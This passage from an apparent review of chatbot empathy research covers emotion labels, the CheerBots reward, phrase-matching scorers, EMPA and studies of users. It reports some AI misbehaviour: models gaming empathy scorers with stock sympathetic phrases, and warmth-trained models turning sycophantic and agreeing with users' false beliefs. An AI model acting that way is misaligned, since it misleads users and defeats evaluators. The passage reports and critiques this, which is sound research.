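To test whether naming the emotion helps, Rashkin and colleagues fine-tuned three networks on EmpatheticDialogues with predicted emotion labels in front of the input. For comparison, they did the same with topic labels, unrelated to emotion, from a classifier trained on newsgroup posts. The table gives the empathy scores with one, three and five labels.

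| Network | No label | Emotion labels (1 / 3 / 5) | Topic labels (1 / 3 / 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, small | 3.76 | 3.44 / 3.54 / 3.42 | 3.72 / 3.64 / 3.34 |
| Retrieval, BERT | 3.71 | 3.93 / 3.73 / 4.08 | 4.03 / 3.73 / 3.72 |
| Generator | 3.25 | 3.16 / 3.09 / 3.32 | 3.09 / 3.09 / 3.46 |

Each score has a standard error of 0.10 to 0.13, so two scores must differ by a little over 0.3 before chance is an unlikely explanation. One emotion label lowered the small retrieval network's score by 0.32, which is 2.1 times the standard error of the difference and just past the usual threshold of 1.96. It raised the BERT network's score by 0.22, only 1.3 times the standard error of the difference. One topic label raised the BERT network's score by 0.32, or 2.1 times the standard error of the difference.

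BERT with five emotion labels scored highest, at 4.08. Its lead of 0.37 over the unlabelled version is 2.4 times the standard error, but it is the best of 18 attempts. Five of the 18 differ from the unlabelled version by more than the threshold, and three of those five are worse. Averaged over all nine versions, emotion labels lowered the empathy score by 0.05 and topic labels by 0.04. If the ratings were independent, any general advantage of emotion labels over topic labels was probably smaller than 0.1.

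Rashkin and colleagues suggest that labels may help large networks but not small ones, and say more experiments would be needed to confirm this. They also trained the networks themselves to predict the emotion. The empathy scores changed by −0.13, +0.09 and +0.11, all less than one standard error.

The labels probably had so little effect for two reasons. The classifier computes its label from the same words the network already receives, so the label adds little new information. The label is also often wrong. The type of classifier that supplied the labels matched the dataset's label 43% of the time, and the best alternative Rashkin and colleagues tested reached 48%.

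Comparing different systems gives a similarly unclear answer. KEMP's developers, Li and colleagues, reported emotion accuracy and empathy scores for five systems.

| System | Emotion accuracy | Empathy |
|---|---|---|
| MoEL | 32.00% | 3.37 |
| EmoPrepend-1 | 33.28% | 3.23 |
| MIME | 34.24% | 3.38 |
| EmpDG | 34.31% | 3.45 |
| KEMP | 39.31% | 3.49 |

MoEL was the least accurate at detecting emotions, but it scored 0.14 higher on empathy than EmoPrepend-1. KEMP was five percentage points more accurate than EmpDG but scored only 0.04 higher on empathy. Across the five systems, the correlation between accuracy and empathy is 0.65, or 0.34 without KEMP. With so few systems, even 0.65 could easily be due to chance. The empathy gaps are also small for a study with three annotators and 100 dialogues, so the table doesn't show that accuracy is irrelevant either.

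Li and colleagues removed KEMP's emotion mechanisms from the part that writes the reply, and emotion accuracy dropped from 39.31% to 35.41%. They compared the two versions only on automatic measures. Human ratings of both would have been a better test of whether the same system seems less empathetic when it gets worse at naming emotions.

### What a correct label is worth

The 32 labels in EmpatheticDialogues include "afraid" and "terrified", "angry" and "furious", and "sentimental" and "nostalgic". The three words speakers used most were "scared", "night" and "i'm" for both "afraid" and "terrified". A classifier that confuses these two labels gets a lower score, although the right reply would usually be the same for both.

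In *CheerBots*, Jhan, Liu and colleagues (2021) merged three of the emotion labels into others, including "terrified" into "afraid". Their classifier's first choice was right 60% of the time, and the right label was among its top three choices 83% of the time, so many of its errors were probably near misses.

A correct label can also favour the worse reply. In one example from the KEMP study, labelled "terrified", the speaker talks about skydiving, mentions a fear of falling, and ends by saying that it gave them "the biggest rush". KEMP replied, "I would have been so scared." A rival system replied that it was sure it had been a lot of fun. KEMP's developers praise its reply for picking up a negative emotion that the other systems missed. KEMP's reply does match the label, but the speaker's last message was about the thrill, which the rival system's reply addresses.

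On DailyDialog, a program that always answers "other" would be right 83.1% of the time without detecting any emotion. Its F1 score would be about 0.91 for "other" and 0 for each of the six emotions. Averaging F1 over all seven labels gives 0.13, which reflects this failure in a way that accuracy does not.

Li and colleagues, who created the DailyDialog dataset, ran into the same problem when they tested systems that choose a stored reply. They measured how often the chosen reply had the same emotion label as the original. Using intention and emotion labels to reorder the candidates raised the figure from 73.7% to 74.3%, while overlap with the original wording fell. Always choosing a reply without emotion would have matched about 83% of the time. Li and colleagues warn that a higher match rate doesn't show that the replies are better.

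### CheerBots: raising the user's mood

Jhan and colleagues went beyond detecting the user's emotion and trained a chatbot to improve it. Their system, CheerBots, works in four steps:

1. A detector assigns an emotion to the user's message. Each emotion has a valence, a number for how pleasant it is, such as −0.12 for "afraid" and 0.85 for "joyful".
2. A predictor chooses the emotion that the reply should express.
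3. A retrieval system picks a stored reply from those with that emotion. Another version of CheerBots writes its reply instead.
4. A simulated user, trained on the speakers' side of EmpatheticDialogues, answers the reply.

The reward is the valence of the simulated user's last message minus the valence of the real user's first one. If the real user starts out afraid (−0.12) and the simulated user ends up joyful (0.85), the reward is 0.97. Jhan and colleagues kept the other parts fixed and trained the predictor with reinforcement learning, which makes choices that earn a high reward more likely.

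Before this training, they tested the emotion filter on its own by having systems pick the original human reply out of 100 candidates. A baseline retrieval system chose correctly 54.13% of the time, and a fine-tuned system with the filter did so 65.08% of the time. The fine-tuned system without the filter reached 62.23%, so most of the gain came from fine-tuning and about three points came from the filter.

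Raters nevertheless preferred the baseline to the filtered system, by 52.6% to 31.1%, with 16.3% ties. Jhan and colleagues did not have people rate the fine-tuned system without the filter, so the filter, the fine-tuning or both could explain the preference.

Training on the reward reversed both results.

| System | Picks the original reply out of 100 | Empathy score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54.13% | 3.41 |
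| Fine-tuned, with emotion filter | 65.08% | 3.33 |
| Fine-tuned, with filter, trained on the reward | 24.75% | 3.65 |
| Human reply | – | 3.51 |

The trained predictor came to favour a few emotions, such as joyful, proud and caring. The filter then often excluded the original reply for expressing a different emotion, and the success rate dropped to 24.75%. Raters preferred the result to the filtered system by 52.7% to 28.3% and to the human reply by 48.1% to 33.2%. The system that agreed least with human listeners about which emotion to express got the highest empathy score.

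The study's design may have contributed to that score. The raters, students at National Taiwan University, saw the speaker's next message as well as the reply, and the empathy question asked whether the speaker had felt more sympathy, so a grateful next message could raise the reply's score. In one conversation, a speaker felt unprepared for a job interview. The reward-trained system suggested that the interview might have gone better than the speaker thought, and the next message was a thank-you for the encouragement. The human listener commiserated and asked whether the speaker had got the job, and the next message was that they hadn't. Jhan and colleagues describe these follow-up messages as human reactions but don't say who wrote them.

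The reward also has little to do with understanding. The detector would probably label the nurse's first message "proud" and give it a high valence. That leaves little room to raise the score, so the reward would not train the system to find out what is wrong. If she did mention her dread, the reward would favour replies that cheer her up, although she wants to talk about saying no. The reward doesn't make the system care about her either. Jhan and colleagues point out that someone could reverse it and train a chatbot to make people angry, sad or anxious.

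### Automatic scorers that reward the right phrases

A chatbot can score well on programs that grade empathy as easily as on programs that detect emotions. Some researchers evaluate chatbots with classifiers trained on EPITOME's human scores. Lee and colleagues cite a 2023 study showing that these classifiers do not always use the conversation and rely on phrases such as "I'm sorry to hear that". A chatbot could therefore score well by repeating such phrases, whatever the user had written.

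Other scorers check only whether the reply's tone matches the user's. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluator for Emotionally Consistent Chatbots*, classify the user's message and the reply as positive or negative. A reply gets 1 point if the two match, 0 if they are opposite, and 0.5 if the reply is neutral. In a test on 141 exchanges, Blenderbot averaged 0.89, humans 0.81 and DialoGPT, another chatbot, 0.69. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between their scorer and human ratings, but it is based on only these three averages.

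This rule would give full marks to "Congratulations!" as a reply to the nurse and only half to "How do you feel about it?" It would probably give 0 to the CheerBots reply about the job interview, which answers a gloomy message with hope. The rule favors replies that share a bad mood, while CheerBots' reward favors replies that lift it, and neither takes into account what the user wants.

### When words and feelings don't match

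The nurse's first message would mislead any program that had only her words, but her face might have shown how she felt. E-THER, a therapy dataset built by Tahir and colleagues, labels exchanges in which a client's words and face don't match. A clinical psychologist checked 100 exchanges and agreed with the annotators on 92 of them about whether there was a mismatch (kappa = 0.76), so people can label mismatches fairly consistently.

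Tahir and colleagues used 16 of the 18 sessions to train models that take in images and text, and tested them on the other two. In training, they gave exchanges with a mismatch up to twice the usual weight. One model, VideoLLaVA, scored 91.8 for "empathic authenticity", against 72.0 for GPT-4V, a general model without this training. Training VideoLLaVA without images lowered its score for following the principles of person-centred therapy by 8.7%.

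But software calculated these scores, largely by looking for phrases. Words such as "right", "okay" and "interesting" count towards authenticity, and "in your situation" counts towards responsive engagement. None of the scores measures whether the model noticed a mismatch. Tahir and colleagues leave ratings by counsellors and other people to future work.

One of the paper's examples shows how the scores can mislead. A client's full statement was "26 years. 27 years." The fully trained model replied that the client was 27 and had "been with them for 3 years", and asked how long they had been in the country. This reply scored 0.433 for responsive engagement. A version trained without images remarked that 26 years must be a long time, and scored 0.300. The higher-scoring reply added details that the client had not given, while the shorter one at least stayed close to the statement.

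E-THER's recordings and labels could support a better test. Evaluators could show a model the same words with two different facial expressions and check whether its reply changes appropriately.

### EMPA: the same reply for two different people

*EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reply suits one person's needs. Language models play users in distress, each with a card that gives a personality, memories, a crisis and a ranking of needs on three dimensions: making sense of the situation, emotional support, and help towards taking action. The chatbot doesn't see the card, so it has to work out from the conversation what the user needs. Another language model, the judge, sees the card and scores the effect of the chatbot's replies on each dimension from −2 to +2.

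The final score depends on whether the help matches the need. Suppose, in simplified form, that the nurse's unmet needs are 3 for making sense of the situation, 4 for emotional support and 0 for action. EMPA divides these by the length of the vector, √(3² + 4² + 0²) = 5, to get weights of 0.6, 0.8 and 0. A reply's score is the weighted sum of its three effects:

- A comforting reply with effects of 0, +2 and 0 scores 2 × 0.8 = 1.6.
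- A pep talk with effects of 0, 0 and +2 scores 0, however rousing it is.
- A reply that comforts but misreads her, with effects of −1, +1 and 0, scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

In real scenarios, EMPA updates the needs as the conversation goes on.

Zhang and colleagues checked the method by reversing some of the priorities on the user's card while keeping 251 replies unchanged. A scorer based only on wording would give each reply the same score as before. EMPA's score fell for 72.5% of the replies, by an average of 1.22 from a starting average of 2.61.

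That is better evidence of attention to the person than most empathy scores provide, but the median drop was only 0.17, so a minority of large drops accounts for most of the average. Some drop was also likely even if the cards had not changed. All 251 replies started with positive scores, and if the judge is inconsistent, replies chosen for their good scores will tend to score lower the next time. Rescoring them with the original cards would show how large this effect is.

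In another check, Zhang and colleagues replaced 98 replies with showy ones, such as emotional platitudes, motivational slogans or psychological jargon. EMPA's score fell for 81.6% of them, by 4.36 on average, while a simpler score rose by 1.65 on average. In the paper's table, the simpler score is a language model's direct judgment without EMPA's criteria, but in the text it is the strength of a reply's effect without its direction. Either way, it was higher for replies with more emotional display, even when they helped less.

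EMPA scores also vary widely between language models. On 30 scenarios, Claude 4.6 Opus scored 107.2, Gemini 3 Pro 99.8 and GPT-4o 33.7, on a scale with no upper limit. Several models in the middle of the ranking kept validating users' feelings without helping them move on, and weaker ones relied on phrases such as "I understand how you feel". However, half the simulated users are guarded, and Zhang and colleagues programmed them to reject generic comfort, so the ranking partly reflects the designers' view of what helps.

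The users' needs in EMPA are known only because someone wrote them on a card. Real users have no card, and they may not know what they want when they start typing. EMPA shows whether a chatbot can infer the needs of a character that one language model wrote and another plays. We don't yet know whether the chatbot can do the same for the nurse.

### Can behaviour show understanding?

Some philosophers hold that understanding is an ability that people show in how they handle a case. A counsellor understands a client if she can say what frightens him, predict what he will find hard next week, and revise her view when he corrects her. We can judge this without examining her brain. By the same standard, a chatbot understands the nurse if its reply changes when her reasons change and stays the same when only her spelling does. Alan Turing argued in 1950 that anyone who demands more than this from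 a machine should, to be consistent, doubt that other people have minds.

On this view, the failures of emotion labels and phrase-matching scorers are reasons to build harder tests. Researchers discovered from the EPITOME classifiers' behaviour that the classifiers did not always use the conversation. EMPA's reversed priorities are the same kind of test. If a system kept passing such tests on new cases, with details that nobody had anticipated, it would be right to say that it understands.

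Other philosophers argue that no behaviour can settle the matter. In John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rule book to answer questions in Chinese. His answers are perfect, but he understands none of them, and Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up the right one. It would pass any test of that length without any intelligence of its own. Lee and colleagues' program with two replies is a tiny version of Block's machine, and it isn't obvious why adding more replies would make it understand.

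Both thought experiments have well-known objections. Some of Searle's critics say that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system of man, rules and room does. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and still not understand Chinese. Block's machine could never exist, because the number of possible conversations is astronomically large. Any real program that handles new cases needs a general method for getting from what people say to what they need. But Block's point survives this objection, because if two programs can behave identically and only one is intelligent, then how a program produces its replies matters as well as what the replies are.

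The disagreement is partly about what "understanding" means. If understanding the nurse means being able to work out why she dreads the job and what she wants to talk about, behaviour is good evidence, provided the tests rule out shortcuts. Denying that a system with this ability "really" understands would not change anyone's prediction of its next reply. If understanding also requires a conscious experience of grasping her situation, behaviour is much weaker evidence, and more rating studies won't help.

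It is harder to tell from a chatbot's behaviour whether it cares about a person than whether it knows what caused their emotion or what they want. People show they care partly by giving things up, such as an evening or a night's sleep, and a chatbot gives up nothing when it answers at three in the morning. Its developers may also have trained it to write warmly, in which case it would write warm replies whether or not it cares.

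Most rating studies don't meet even the behavioural standard, because raters see replies to only one version of each story. Researchers could write two versions of the nurse's message, one in which she would be managing her friends and one in which she would have to move her children to another city, and ask raters to match each reply to its version. If raters can't, the chatbot has responded to the promotion and the dread but not to the reason for the dread, however high its empathy score.

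## What a high empathy score says about effects on users

Developers and health services want high empathy scores because they expect them to lead to results such as users coming back, feeling better or making better decisions. Some recent studies have tested this by letting people choose who would answer them, checking whether warm replies were also correct, or following users for weeks.

### Rated higher, chosen less often

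In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose to receive a reply from a human or an AI and then rated it. In the first three of four experiments, they imagined themselves in short scenes, such as finding that their father had died in his sleep. For each scene, they picked a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" or "AI" and read a reply that really came from that source. In the fourth, they described six situations from their own lives and later received replies to one or two of them.

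| Experiment | Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Human chosen | AI's lead in ratings (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 | Crisis responders and writers picked for quality | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 | Online workers, one per participant | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The last column shows the AI's lead in empathy, except in the first experiment, where it averages six ratings such as "compassionate" and "makes me feel cared for". Wenger and colleagues call the pattern the "AI empathy choice paradox". The pattern is milder than the name suggests, since participants chose the AI about four times in ten, and a quarter of those in the first and last experiments chose it most of the time. Better human writing also cut the AI's lead from 0.83 to 0.18.

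People may choose human empathy because they value the effort behind it. Participants did rate replies as more empathetic when they thought the writer had tried harder, but in all four experiments they thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans. Wenger and colleagues can't tell whether participants believed this or answered as if the AI were a person. Cameron offers another explanation in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), that people may accept clumsier empathy from someone who knows them and chooses to be with them. If so, people could reasonably prefer the lower-rated source, because they rate only the words but also consider the sender when choosing. The experiments could not test this because the humans in them were strangers to the participants.

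The ratings also have a selection problem. Participants rated only the replies they had chosen, so every AI score comes from an occasion when someone wanted an AI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of choosing an AI from the effect of talking to one. Its participants recalled a recent emotional experience, chose whether to share it with a human or an AI, and then got one or the other at random. Knowing which they had, they chatted by text for five minutes with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 or another participant. The analysis covered 529 people who talked to an AI and 415 who talked to a human. Only those who had chosen an AI rated its support above a human's.

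The AI's advantage disappeared among people who wanted a person but got a chatbot. This matters for any service that replaces staff with a chatbot, and an average over only the people willing to use one would not show it.

### Why chatbots win some comparisons and lose others

*The Illusion of Empathy* (Liu, Giorgi and colleagues, 2024) analysed 155 conversations in which crowdworkers discussed a news article they had just read, 96 with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and 59 with another person. The workers rated the human partners as more empathetic than the chatbots. Nobody explicitly told the workers that they might be talking to a chatbot, but the chatbot's messages began with "Bot:".

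Afterwards, the workers rated from 1 to 7 how far they thought their partner "had genuine empathy". Humans averaged 5.42 and chatbots 4.04. Humans also scored higher on six narrower questions, rated from 0 to 4. The gap was 0.75 for sharing the user's emotions and 0.33 for seeing the user's point of view, but users felt equally close to both kinds of partner.

Liu, Giorgi and colleagues also report that chatbots scored more than a point higher than humans on overall conversation quality, on a 5-point scale. The regressions behind that figure included the user's rating of the partner's empathy or closeness, so it compares chatbots and humans with the same rating. In the regression with the general empathy question, each extra point of empathy was associated with 0.37 more points of quality for a human and 0.19 for a chatbot. If the researchers entered the empathy ratings unadjusted, the chatbot's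 full lead applies only at an empathy rating of zero, which is off the scale, and shrinks by 0.18 with each point above that. Only the 102 conversations from 2024 had quality ratings, and just 25 of those were between humans. The chatbots may well have been pleasant partners, but the size of their lead is uncertain.

People who read other people's exchanges usually reach the opposite conclusion about empathy. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) had 556 people compare AI and human replies to accounts of personal experiences. The readers found the AI replies more compassionate, even when the human replies came from trained crisis responders and even when the researchers disclosed who had written each reply.

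| Study | Who rated | What they knew about the source | Rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues | Readers of replies to other people | Disclosed in some experiments | AI |
| Wenger and colleagues | People who had chosen the source | Everything | AI |
| Shi, Fang and colleagues | People who had chatted with a partner assigned at random | Everything | AI, if they had asked for it |
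| Liu, Giorgi and colleagues | People who had chatted with the partner | "Bot:" before each message | Human |

An AI label lowered scores in the study of human- and AI-written advice, and it probably matters here too. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing* describes nine experiments in which over 6,000 participants rated identical messages higher when they believed a person had written them. According to a summary from Harvard, the AI label made almost no difference to ratings of messages that showed understanding, but it lowered ratings of messages that shared feelings or expressed care. Liu, Giorgi and colleagues found gaps in the same order. People apparently accept that a program understood what they said more readily than they accept that it feels anything.

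The label can't be the whole explanation, because the AI kept its lead after disclosure in the study by Ovsyannikova and colleagues. The question probably matters too, since whether a reply is compassionate depends mostly on the text, while whether a partner had genuine empathy depends on the partner's mind. A user who believes that programs feel nothing has to give a low rating for genuine empathy, however good the messages were. The chatbots in *The Illusion of Empathy* were also told to write no more than two sentences at a time, which ruled out the long, attentive-looking replies that readers tend to rate highly.

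### Chatbots and health professionals

In medicine, the evidence comes almost entirely from readers. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a review of fifteen studies of patient care by Howcroft and colleagues, found that chatbots scored significantly higher for empathy in thirteen. Doctors scored higher in the other two, both in dermatology. The review could pool thirteen of the fifteen studies, all of which tested ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In the pooled results, chatbots scored 0.87 standard deviations higher than professionals (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). With a gap of that size, a randomly picked chatbot reply would be rated more empathetic than a randomly picked professional's reply about 73% of the time.

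The average combines very different results. For GPT-3.5 alone, the lead was 0.51 and not statistically significant. Individual studies ranged from 0.99 in favour of dermatologists to 2.08 in favour of GPT-4 answering patients' complaints. In the review, I², the share of variation between studies not due to chance, was 97%. The published figures for the nine GPT-4 studies imply that a similar study in a new setting could find an advantage of anywhere from zero to about two standard deviations.

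The only study that used a validated scale, CARE, found that the chatbot led by just 0.15, the smallest lead in any study where the chatbot came out ahead. That study used GPT-3.5 and only four patient emails, so the scale may not be why the lead was small. Answer length probably explains part of the lead in other studies. In a study of questions about plastic surgery, ChatGPT's full answers scored significantly higher than the professionals' answers, but its brief answers did not.

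All the raters were observers, including doctors, students and people standing in for patients, and nearly all rated the replies without knowing who had written them. Real patients usually already know the person who answers. Only two of the fifteen studies compared the chatbot with professionals replying to their own patients. One favored the chatbot and the other favored the dermatologists.

The pooled result suggests only that people who read single written answers without knowing the source usually find GPT-4's more empathetic than those of health professionals, who may have had little time to write. Howcroft and colleagues infer that text-based AI is unlikely to harm patients through a lack of empathy. But the studies did not measure harm or benefit to patients, and the reviewers themselves say the clinical relevance of the difference is uncertain.

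### Warm answers and wrong answers

A reply can be kind but false, and ratings of empathy, relevance and fluency do not measure whether it is true. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested whether making a model warmer also makes it wrong more often. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style with the same content, then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. *Nature* published the final version in 2026 under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

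Human raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer. The models also gave more wrong answers:

- 8.6 percentage points more on medical exam questions
- 8.4 points more on questions that invite common misconceptions
- 5.4 points more on conspiracy theories
- 4.9 points more on trivia

The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the test. The abstract reports error-rate increases of 10 to 30 percentage points, which must describe particular models or conditions, since the overall average increase was 7.4 points.

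The gap widened to 11.9 points when the message also expressed sadness, and was about 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the paper's example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model responds with sympathy and agrees. All the warm models except the smallest did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem.

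*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes that empathy causes these declines. It argues that any further training on casual conversations can make a model forget other skills, so a fair test needs a comparison model trained on the same conversations with their tone unchanged. The researchers rebuilt the training data at a larger scale of 15,870 conversations and trained three small models, each with about 8 billion parameters, separately on a neutral and a warm version. The table averages their accuracy on three tests that Ibrahim and colleagues also used: trivia, common misconceptions and medical exams.

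| Model | Before training | Neutral replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66% | 62% | 60% |
| Qwen3 | 67% | 62% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63% | 54% | 58% |

Neutral training did about as much damage as warm training. For these models the training itself seems to have caused most of the loss.

However, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of their models, as a control, on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, and these models did about as well as the originals or better. The two results are compatible if small models forget more easily. The cold control covered only the larger models, and only the smallest warm model lost general knowledge. The October 2026 study also trained on ten times as many conversations.

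Two other findings in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* count against its title. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on trivia fell from 73% to 62% when it was instructed to be warm in every reply, and forgetting can't explain that drop because the model wasn't retrained. Scores for honesty under pressure also fell in all three small models after training on uniformly warm examples that resembled the test questions, in Llama's case from 0.50 to 0.27. Every model scored higher on honesty when its tone was matched to the task, with warmth kept for emotional conversations, than when it was uniformly warm.

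A chatbot can be warm without being less accurate, but making it warm in every context often reduces its accuracy. An empathy score doesn't show whether a developer has avoided this problem.

### Pretend empathy

Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that chatbots offer a "pretend empathy" that loosens people's hold on reality, as Kitson (2026) reports in *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn*. Parents in her research described children who were convinced that a person was inside the phone. Adults who use chatbots heavily have similar trouble, according to the university's announcement of her book *Artificial Intimacy*. She argues that once people feel connected to a machine, they start to believe that it is alive and loves them. On this view, a high empathy score is a warning sign because it measures how convincing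 the pretence is.

The strongest reply is that someone who feels heard may be better off whatever the source, and a program doesn't get tired or avoid painful subjects and is available at any hour. *In praise of empathic AI* describes work by Inzlicht, Cameron and two colleagues on where such empathy could help and where it could do harm. Cameron argues that researchers should believe people who call it valuable. Wenger thinks it may be most valuable when people have nobody else to talk to. Participants in their experiments felt heard even when they knew an AI had written the reply, so the effect does not depend on deceiving them.

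*Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* compares empathic AI to a placebo and argues that even clear benefits may not justify using it. A doctor who prescribes a sugar pill may relieve a patient's pain but still mislead the patient. The analogy is weaker for people who know they are talking to a program, but that knowledge may not protect them for long. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, by Kirk and colleagues, reports month-long trials of relationship-seeking chatbots. Users came to see such a chatbot as more of a friend and less of a tool, and the four weeks of conversations also shifted their beliefs about whether AI is conscious.

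### Wellbeing, reliance and decisions

The reply to Turkle depends on people being better off, which an empathy rating does not measure. Kirk and colleagues did measure it, in trials that assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 to have a single conversation. Some participants got a warm, relationship-seeking version of the chatbot and others a cold, formal one.

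On scales from 0 to 100, users of the warm versions scored about 10 points higher on feeling connected and understood, which is close to what empathy ratings measure. Yet four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological and social health. They were also about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 3 points more reliant on the chatbot. The feeling of being understood declined over the month, and did so faster with the warm versions.

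This trial shows that people can feel better understood for a month without becoming measurably happier or healthier. It does not refute the case for empathic AI, because the participants were a cross-section of the population. Few of them probably badly needed someone to talk to, and those who didn't had little to gain. A trial among isolated people might turn out differently.

Reliance can also change where people look for help. Shi, Fang and colleagues found that talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one next time, whether or not they had wanted to at first. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people had short daily conversations with a chatbot. Those whose conversations were personal came to prefer AI more and humans less. The study measured preferences, so it can't show whether these people later talked less to their friends. A study that only collected ratings of the same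 chatbot might have found that users were satisfied and missed the change in their preferences.

Ratings are worst at showing whether users make good decisions. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) reports interviews with young adults who have AI companions, many of whom describe relief. One man was frustrated by a therapist who kept giving him advice and asking whether he had tried it, and he valued companions that would just listen. Another had used medication to cope with anxiety and exams. His companion helped him manage the stress and suggested activities to improve his physical health, and he stopped taking the medication and left therapy. He would presumably rate the companion highly for empathy. Whether stopping was a good decision depends on how his anxiety has been since, and on whether anyone with medical training knew about it.
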